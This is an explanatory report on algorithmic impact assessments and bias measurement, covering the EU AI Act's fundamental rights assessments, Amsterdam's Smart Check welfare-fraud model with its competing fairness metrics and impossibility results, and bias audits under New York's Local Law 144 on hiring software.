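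Institutions need measurable impacts, because a regulator can hardly order a hospital to reduce unfairness without saying what it will check. But the measure may stop reflecting the harm. In 2016 the council of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a study of how a proposed development would affect the city. The consultants converted its effects on schools, street safety and jobs into effects on the city's budget. This let the council compare very different effects, but it meant that crowded classrooms counted only as a cost to the city.

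The same can happen with the hospital's software. Suppose the hospital agrees to compare how often different groups of applicants reach an interview with a manager, counting only those who complete the video. Of 1,000 people who start, 100 have a stammer. The software cannot transcribe 40 of them, and they give up. Of the 60 who finish, 12 get an interview. All 900 of the other applicants finish, and 180 of them get one. The rate is 20 per cent for both groups, so the assessment reports no impact. But only 12 per cent of the applicants with a stammer who started the video got an interview.

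Better counting would reveal that harm, but not the harms that remain when a system works as intended. Even if the hospital's software transcribed everyone perfectly, applicants for a clerical job would still have to let a machine judge their character, and no error rate would measure that.

The impacts that assessments measure can also come to reflect actual harms more closely. American environmental assessments, which date from a 1970 law, have gradually expanded to cover traffic, archaeological remains, public health and how fairly earlier pollution was spread among local communities. Lawsuits, legislation and research brought about these changes, as people kept challenging what the assessors had left out.

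### What a bare list lacks

Data & Society's researchers compared five established kinds of assessment, covering public budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. They found ten components common to all five, and even a very good list of harms supplies few of them.

| Component | What it settles | What a bare list supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm gives the assessment force | Nothing |
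| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | Nothing |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the assessment | Nothing |
| Time frame | Whether it happens before use, afterwards or repeatedly | Nothing |
| Public access | Who may read it | Nothing |
| Public consultation | Who can contribute to it | Nothing, unless outsiders helped to write the list |
| Method | How assessors work out the likely effects | A partial method, if the team used a taxonomy |
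| Assessors | Who carries it out, and how independent they are | Usually the organisation's own staff |
| Impacts | What assessors will measure to stand in for the harms | Nothing |
| Harms and redress | What people may suffer, and how someone will put it right | The harms, without the redress |

A case from Wyoming shows how the components work together. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land, which triggered an environmental assessment. Consultants surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains, then compared the plan with a smaller one and with not drilling at all. The Bureau of Land Management, which could have refused the permit, published the results and invited comments from anyone before deciding to issue it. The company had hired the consultants itself, so even in this fairly complete procedure the assessors had limited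 independence.

Other kinds of assessment have larger gaps. A company that commissions a study of its human rights effects usually also decides which findings to act on, so it is both the actor and the forum. Assessments can also be badly timed. The assessors have little to examine if the hospital hasn't yet chosen the software's settings, and they can change very little if it waits until the week before launch.

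The report deliberately recommends no single arrangement of the ten components, on the grounds that the right one depends on the setting and on who helps design it. This is reasonable, but the report leaves open how thoroughly each component must be addressed, so an organisation could address all ten feebly and call its assessment complete.

### Who can challenge the document

Even a thorough assessment changes little if the regulator doesn't read it. Metcalf and colleagues therefore think accountability needs more than Bovens's two parties, an actor and the forum it answers to. A regulator that deals only with developers gradually comes to judge them by the developers' own standards, so the public must also be able to hold the regulator to account, mainly through the courts.

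American environmental law again supplies the model. People who object to a project often sue the agency that accepted the assessment, because suing the company would require proof of a more direct harm. They can argue that the assessment left out something important or measured it badly, or that the agency should have insisted on a less harmful design. Such lawsuits by campaigners against environmental racism, together with growing public concern, led to an executive order requiring agencies to consider environmental justice.

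People harmed by software seldom have a document to challenge. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video-makers accused YouTube of restricting their work because of their race. They pointed out that a prominent Google researcher had complained about the company's biased filtering tools. The court said it could not know whether YouTube used those tools. YouTube had no duty to publish an assessment that might have answered the question.

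Metcalf and colleagues propose a public right to read assessments, access for researchers, and closer links between regulators and the bodies that set technical standards, where the public can comment on how developers measure harm. They argue by analogy, since no country had such a system for algorithms when they wrote. They acknowledge that judges in environmental cases often decide whether an agency followed the right procedure, not whether it reached the right answer. A developer with good lawyers can therefore document a harmful project properly and still build it, but the procedure still gives opponents something to contest before any harm occurs.

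### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act will soon require some organisations to make this kind of assessment, covering effects on fundamental rights, before they use a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include hiring and decisions on public benefits. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, the duty applies to public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or assess insurance risks. The public hospital would therefore have to assess its hiring software. A supermarket chain using the same software would not, although the applicants it rejected would lose just as much.

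Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires much more than a list of harms. In its assessment, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also name the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, explain how people will oversee the system, and state what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The law provides the assessment's legitimacy, trigger and time frame, and the deployer must update the assessment when these details change.

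The forum is weaker because Article 27 does not make the deployer wait for approval after sending its results to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are lawful. CECU describes the exercise as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template.

The Act is weaker still on consultation. *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a guide by the law firm Timelex, explains that the Act only encourages public-sector deployers to consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The hospital could name people who stammer as an affected group without speaking to any of them. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase procedure based on human rights standards, but nobody has to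 follow it.

Deployers may also reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, accepts this where the two assessments overlap, but warns that deployers may cite the data protection assessment and skip the new one. In practice, data protection assessments concentrate on security. The hospital's assessment would probably specify how long it keeps the videos, but might well miss the applicants who gave up because the software could not understand them.

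The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. EDRi points out that systems already on the market by then may escape the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, which gives developers a reason to sell early. Public authorities must meet the relevant obligations on such systems by 2 August 2030. The signatories campaigned against the amendments and call them a rollback, but welcome the survival of the rights assessment, which industry had pressed legislators to remove or replace.

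On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites public comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template, and the comment period partly meets that request. But the draft will be tested by deployers rather than by the people whose rights it concerns.

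How deployers grade the risks will matter too. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of risks to each right separately, on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging. If the hospital found minor risks to nine rights and a grave risk to one, averaging them would make the software look fairly harmless.

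### What a duty to look for harms can change

Even a weak duty to investigate harms may be better than none, because organisations often have good reason not to look for them. A company that knows of a danger and does nothing can be liable for it, so not knowing is safer for the company. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about the harm smoking did, but a firm that has never studied its product has nothing to conceal. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a legal duty to investigate changes this incentive, even if firms comply imperfectly.

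Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), a submission to a US government agency, makes the same case for regulation. It argues that requiring organisations to identify harms creates an opportunity for "meaningful changes to the internal practices of organizations". Developers have to think about consequences before launch, when changes are still easy to make. In the hospital, a recruitment officer who worries about the video stage is more likely to say so if she has to list on a form who might be unable to complete it.

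This defence is plausible, but the submission supports it with reasoning and comparisons with other fields, and does not measure how organisations behaved before and after such a rule. The EU cannot yet provide that evidence either. Its Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reports that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. FRA's slides on the findings add that awareness has grown somewhat since 2020, but that existing impact assessments did not systematically consider these risks. These findings show why deployers need guidance, but they predate the new duty, so they cannot show whether it will work.

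Data & Society warns that checklists and closed-ended questionnaires for developers do not reveal effects on the world or new kinds of harm, and that people need a way to describe harm from their own experience. The EU's template is also a questionnaire, and the Commission plans to offer it as an automated tool that deployers can fill in easily. It could still prompt real enquiry if the questions are open and the hospital has to say whom it asked, but it probably won't if a member of staff can complete it from the supplier's brochure.

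### Signs of an empty assessment

The clearest sign that an impact assessment only lists harms is a harm with no named owner, threshold or remedy. For example, a hospital that uses software to transcribe applicants' video interviews might write, "The software may disadvantage applicants with speech impairments; staff will monitor this." This identifies a real problem but doesn't commit anyone to act. A more useful entry would make the head of recruitment responsible for suspending the video stage if more than 5 per cent of any group gave up because of transcription failures. It would also promise everyone affected an interview with a manager within ten days, before the hospital filled the job. An outsider could then check whether the hospital had kept these commitments, even if the hospital disputed the 5 per cent threshold.

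The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models already asks them to assign responsibility for owning the most serious risks, overseeing them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. To manage a risk, its owner needs both a budget and the authority to switch the software off.

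An assessment is also suspect if "human oversight" is its answer to every harm, especially when the overseer is a manager who sees only the names at the top of the ranking and cannot rescue applicants below them. It is suspect, too, if it lists only harms the supplier can fix with better data, and none that would require the hospital to hire differently. If the supplier has updated the software three times since anyone last opened the assessment, the assessment describes a system the hospital no longer uses.

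## Measuring bias: what the figures show and what they leave out

A list of harms can include the risk that a system wrongly suspects some groups more often than others, but establishing whether it does requires counting cases. Few deployers let outsiders see the records needed for that count. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies actually use.

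Amsterdam is an exception. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and it later gave journalists the model, its documentation and data on its results. The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam's fraud model also turned out to be biased. Smart Check is a good test of what measurement can do because its builders wanted it to be fair and kept checking whether it was.

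### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

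The model used 15 features of each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features like postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check.

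The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's beneficiaries. The label covered serious mistakes in an application as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively.

### One model, four answers

Any comparison of error rates starts from four counts for each group: the people the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, should have flagged but didn't, and rightly left alone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentages for the original model from which these counts can be calculated.

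| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

Dividing the wrong flags by different totals gives different measures of bias.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
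| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ everyone with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the first three measures the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants. A blameless non-Dutch applicant was 1.7 times as likely to be under suspicion as a blameless Dutch one. On the false discovery rate the model looks biased against the Dutch, because a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing wrong. (New York's hiring law relies on yet another measure, the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates.)

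Each measure suits a different concern. Someone who wants the state to give every group equal attention will compare the shares flagged. An investigator reviewing a flagged case needs the false discovery rate, because if it differs between groups, the same flag is weaker evidence against some people than against others. An innocent applicant will care most about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being flagged. If a flag brought extra help, as in the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the main concern would be people who needed help but were not flagged.

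Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that overlooked the effect on vulnerable groups. But equal false positive shares can still leave blameless people in one group at higher risk than those in another. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, the same as the Dutch share. The model would then have met the city's standard of fairness, wrongly flagging 137 people in each group of 1,000. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 of the Dutch, so the false positive rate would have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

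None of these measures amounts to a legal finding of discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists often do not know how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test.

All of the measures also depend on who decided which flags were wrong. If investigators find fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they will count some wrong flags as correct. If they had mistakenly upheld just 33 of the 354 flags in the first row of the non-Dutch column, the true false discovery rate would be 39.6 per cent, the same as for the Dutch, and the only evidence of bias against Dutch applicants would disappear.

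Readers can make these calculations because the journalists obtained all four counts. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent code that city officials ran on the real data, returning only the totals. They did this for eight ways of grouping applicants, for three sets of data, and for the model before and after the city tried to correct it. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results. Still, when an office publishes all four counts rather than only its preferred measure, outsiders can calculate whichever measure they think matters.

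### Why the measures disagree

A short formula links three error rates to the base rate p, which is the share of a group that warrants investigation. The error rates are the false positive rate (FPR), the false discovery rate (FDR) and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of those warranting investigation whom the model misses.

The right flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and the wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of the false discovery rate, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every right one. So

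(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × FDR/(1 − FDR),

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

For Dutch applicants, p was about 47 per cent and the model missed 55.6 per cent of the cases it should have flagged. For non-Dutch applicants, p was about 60 per cent and it missed 40.8 per cent. Putting these into the formula gives

Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26
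Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44

which matches the published false positive rates. It has to, since the formula follows from the definitions and holds for any set of four counts. Its use is in separating the reasons for a gap. The difference in base rates alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times the Dutch one. The model also caught a larger share of the non-Dutch cases, which multiplied the ratio by 1.33, while its lower false discovery rate for this group multiplied it by 0.76. Together these give the ratio of 1.7.

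The values of p do not establish that most of the gap came from a real difference between the groups, because p is only the share of people whom city staff judged to warrant investigation. Such cases were also far more common in the data than among ordinary applicants.

### COMPAS and the impossibility results

The dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score for defendants, made the formula important. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people low-risk only about half as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were accurate, but they relied on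 different measures. ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. She used the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and derived the formula above (in terms of 1 − FDR, the share of flags that are right). If a tool makes some right flags and some wrong ones, and its false discovery rate is the same for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same for those groups. When FDR and FNR are equal across the groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side of the formula, so FPR must differ too.

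According to the records, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants in Broward County reoffended within two years. If the false discovery and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so no cutoff could have removed every disparity. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high-risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cutoff they preferred.

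She also calculated that, if a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between blameless members of the two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a Smart Check flag had delayed an applicant's first payment by four weeks, a gap of 18 percentage points would have made blameless non-Dutch applicants wait on average five days longer than blameless Dutch ones.

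Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result about scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people in either group who get a score of 0.3, 30 per cent have the property in question, such as going on to reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the property get the same average score in both groups.
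- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the property get the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To prove this, let x be the average score of people in a group without the property and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups. If x is above zero, then p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y) in both groups, so their base rates are equal. If x is zero, y must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

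The proof holds no matter how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers, so Amsterdam could not have avoided the conflict by returning to caseworkers.

The results take the base rates as given. The Broward County figures depend partly on whom the police arrested, so unequal policing may account for some of the 12-point difference. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and neither theorem establishes which measure a court or a city should prefer.

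### Narrowing one gap does not always widen another

These proofs rule out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but they do not rule out narrowing the gaps on all of them. People often draw a stronger conclusion than the proofs support. Lighthouse Reports, for example, compares Amsterdam's problem to whack-a-mole and claims that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

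Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Imagine that the city had cancelled a third of its non-Dutch flags at random.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, a third of flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 60.5% |
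| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Four of the gaps shrink, some of them greatly, and the fifth does not change. But the city would miss another 118 cases in every 1,000 non-Dutch applications, and it would openly treat people differently by nationality. A more accurate model would be a better way to narrow the gaps. A perfect one would make no errors in either group, though it would still flag 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others.

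Whether a real model can come close to meeting several definitions of fairness at once depends on how much inequality people will accept. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for models whose false positive, false negative and false discovery rates differed only slightly between groups. They found many, even when the groups' base rates differed moderately, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. Such models were often easier to find when an institution could select only a few people, as with a fixed number of loans or interviews. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) described a method developed at LinkedIn that adjusts a finished model's outputs. It reduced the gaps on three supposedly incompatible definitions of fairness with little loss of performance.

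The apparent conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues comes mostly from what counts as "approximate". They proved that even approximate fairness on their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This requirement becomes stricter as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, but a tolerance of several percentage points leaves considerable room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. Whether five points is a small gap is again a matter of judgement, since among 10,000 blameless applicants it means 500 more people under suspicion.

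### The correction and the pilot

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

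The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which is unusual. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Without this comparison, the city would have been judging the model as if its caseworkers were fair.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 50 of them with that label. If each of the 60 counts as slightly less than one case and each of the 50 as slightly more, both groups can end up with the equivalent of 55 labelled cases. Applicants without the label get the opposite adjustment to the labelled applicants in their group. The model is then less likely to associate features common among non-Western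 applicants with a need for investigation.

This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. So did the existing gap in how the model treated full-time parents and people without children, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

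Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two broad groups would not protect people who belonged to several at once. For example, if there were 100 people in each of four groups, the model might wrongly flag 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. Dutch people and migrants would each have 30 wrong flags per 200 people, and so would men and women, but migrant women would be wrongly flagged twice as often as migrant men.

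When the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, the bias reversed. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation, which made a cutoff of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. If only 7 per cent of applicants had warranted investigation and the model's error rates had stayed at the original Dutch levels, it would have rightly flagged 31 of every 1,000 applications and wrongly flagged about 240, so nearly nine flags in ten would have been wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have fixed this,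 but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may partly explain the result. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated the sexes alike. This does not make the result harmless, and a pilot of this size could not have shown convincingly that the model was fair either.

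According to the city's own, milder account on the research platform Open Research Amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because they published their data and code. The evidence on bias may have been inconclusive, but that was no reason to continue.

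In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council backed him the following April. He said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that showed such bias. The pilot was stopped in large part because the city had measured that bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, found the problem within months, before the system became routine, and someone with the power to stop it had to defend the figures to elected councillors.

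However, his condition was that the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No model could have met that condition, and neither could the caseworkers. A sample always leaves some doubt, and the impossibility results show that any imperfect model will look unfair on some measure when base rates differ.

### Objections that better figures would not answer

Long before the pilot, people whom Smart Check would assess objected to it through Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare and work. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council concluded in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

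Some of the council's objections concerned bias. It said that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and the developers removed age and some other variables in response. But the council also argued that because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. Equal error rates would not have answered either of these points, since the model would still have scored every applicant to find a few cases of fraud.

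The city took the advice on variables and went ahead with the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right about the outcome, but fear of wrongful investigation is reasonable in a discussion of a fraud detector, particularly in the Netherlands.

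Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* now presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input". It leaves out that the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023, weeks after the pilot ended, the city's executive proposed abolishing it, and the city council withdrew the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone does not show that the abolition was connected to the pilot.

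Other benefit recipients may feel much as the council did. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of their views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of such systems.

### The lessons people drew

De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another year to refine the model. They had a reasonable case, since they could plausibly explain the excess of flags and no government system works perfectly at its first trial. But another year of testing on live applications would have meant more wrongful investigations, and the city had already spent half a million euros on a model that did no better than its staff. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, decided against using AI to assess applicants at all.

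Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was also uneasy that when the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Part of the answer is that a model applies one rule to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers differ and an applicant may get a more sympathetic one. Chen is still right that stopping a biased model doesn't help the people whom biased staff wrongly investigate.

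IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified and what counts as bias. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. Anke van der Vliet, a veteran member of the Participation Council, knew without the test results that the existing process discriminated, since the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living and with the paperwork recipients must file whenever their circumstances change.

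De Zwart's criticism goes furthest. He considers it illegitimate to judge citizens by data on past behaviour, however well the city tests its models, and he asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a tool would also need testing for bias, mainly to see whom it missed. Someone it flagged wrongly would usually get an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than a visit from an investigator.

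Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers. By June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

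## Making audits lead to answers: New York's hiring law and other cases

Amsterdam tested Smart Check voluntarily, and an alderman then had to defend the results to elected councillors. Most deployers face no such pressure to look for bias. New York City tried to create some with Local Law 144, passed in 2021. Since July 2023, employers who use certain hiring software in the city have had to commission a bias audit of it every year and publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products in *Null Compliance*. Researchers have since examined most of what the law produced, so it is a good test of whether a bias audit can make anyone answer for a system.

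### What the law asks of an employer

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request a different selection process. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

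The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

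Under American federal agencies' four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978, a hiring method is generally considered to disadvantage a group if the group's selection rate is below four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, and with one fewer success it would fall below the threshold.

The rule is only a rough guide, and it ignores the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of ten or more in the number advanced would arise by chance roughly one time in six, even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 10,000 of each, a tool that advanced 5,000 men and 4,250 women would pass with a ratio of 0.85, though chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

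New York does not require employers to meet even this rule. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. One city department checks the audits, while a separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's ban on discrimination. A rejected applicant might be able to use a low ratio in a lawsuit, but nobody is required to investigate it.

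The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good workers. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. So could the video software whose personality scores changed when German journalists added a bookcase, if bookcases were equally common in every group's videos.

### How unknown applicants can hide a low ratio

Applicants often leave questions about their race or sex blank. New York's auditors must report how many did so, but they exclude them from the ratios. Suppose another 20 people in the example apply without stating their sex, and 16 of them are women.

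| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex stated | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Sex not stated | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | |
| Everyone | 52 of 104 (50%) | 42 of 116 (36.2%) | 0.72 |

The auditor can calculate only the first row and reports 0.80, although the true ratio is well below the line. Nobody has cheated.

An auditor who does not know who the 20 were can still work out how misleading the published ratio might be. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group. If there are x of them, then

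women advanced ÷ (women + x) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (women advanced + x) ÷ (women + x).

In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33 per cent (40/120) to 50 per cent (60/120). If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. The same published audit is therefore compatible with both a clear breach of the four-fifths rule and equal rates for women and men.

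The researchers acknowledge that the 20 people who left the question blank are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. But even if only half were women, the ratio could be as low as 0.73. It would help to calculate the share of these people who advanced, which the law does not require auditors to do. Only four of the 20 advanced, and that 20 per cent rate should prompt the auditor to find out who they were.

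### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and auditors' websites. They then compared their list with other researchers' lists. The search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had properly saved it.

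They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with each audit examining one tool for one type of job. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while an industry report says that over 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap shows how little of the hiring software in use the public can learn about. It does not measure how many companies are breaking the law, because much of that software may fall outside it.

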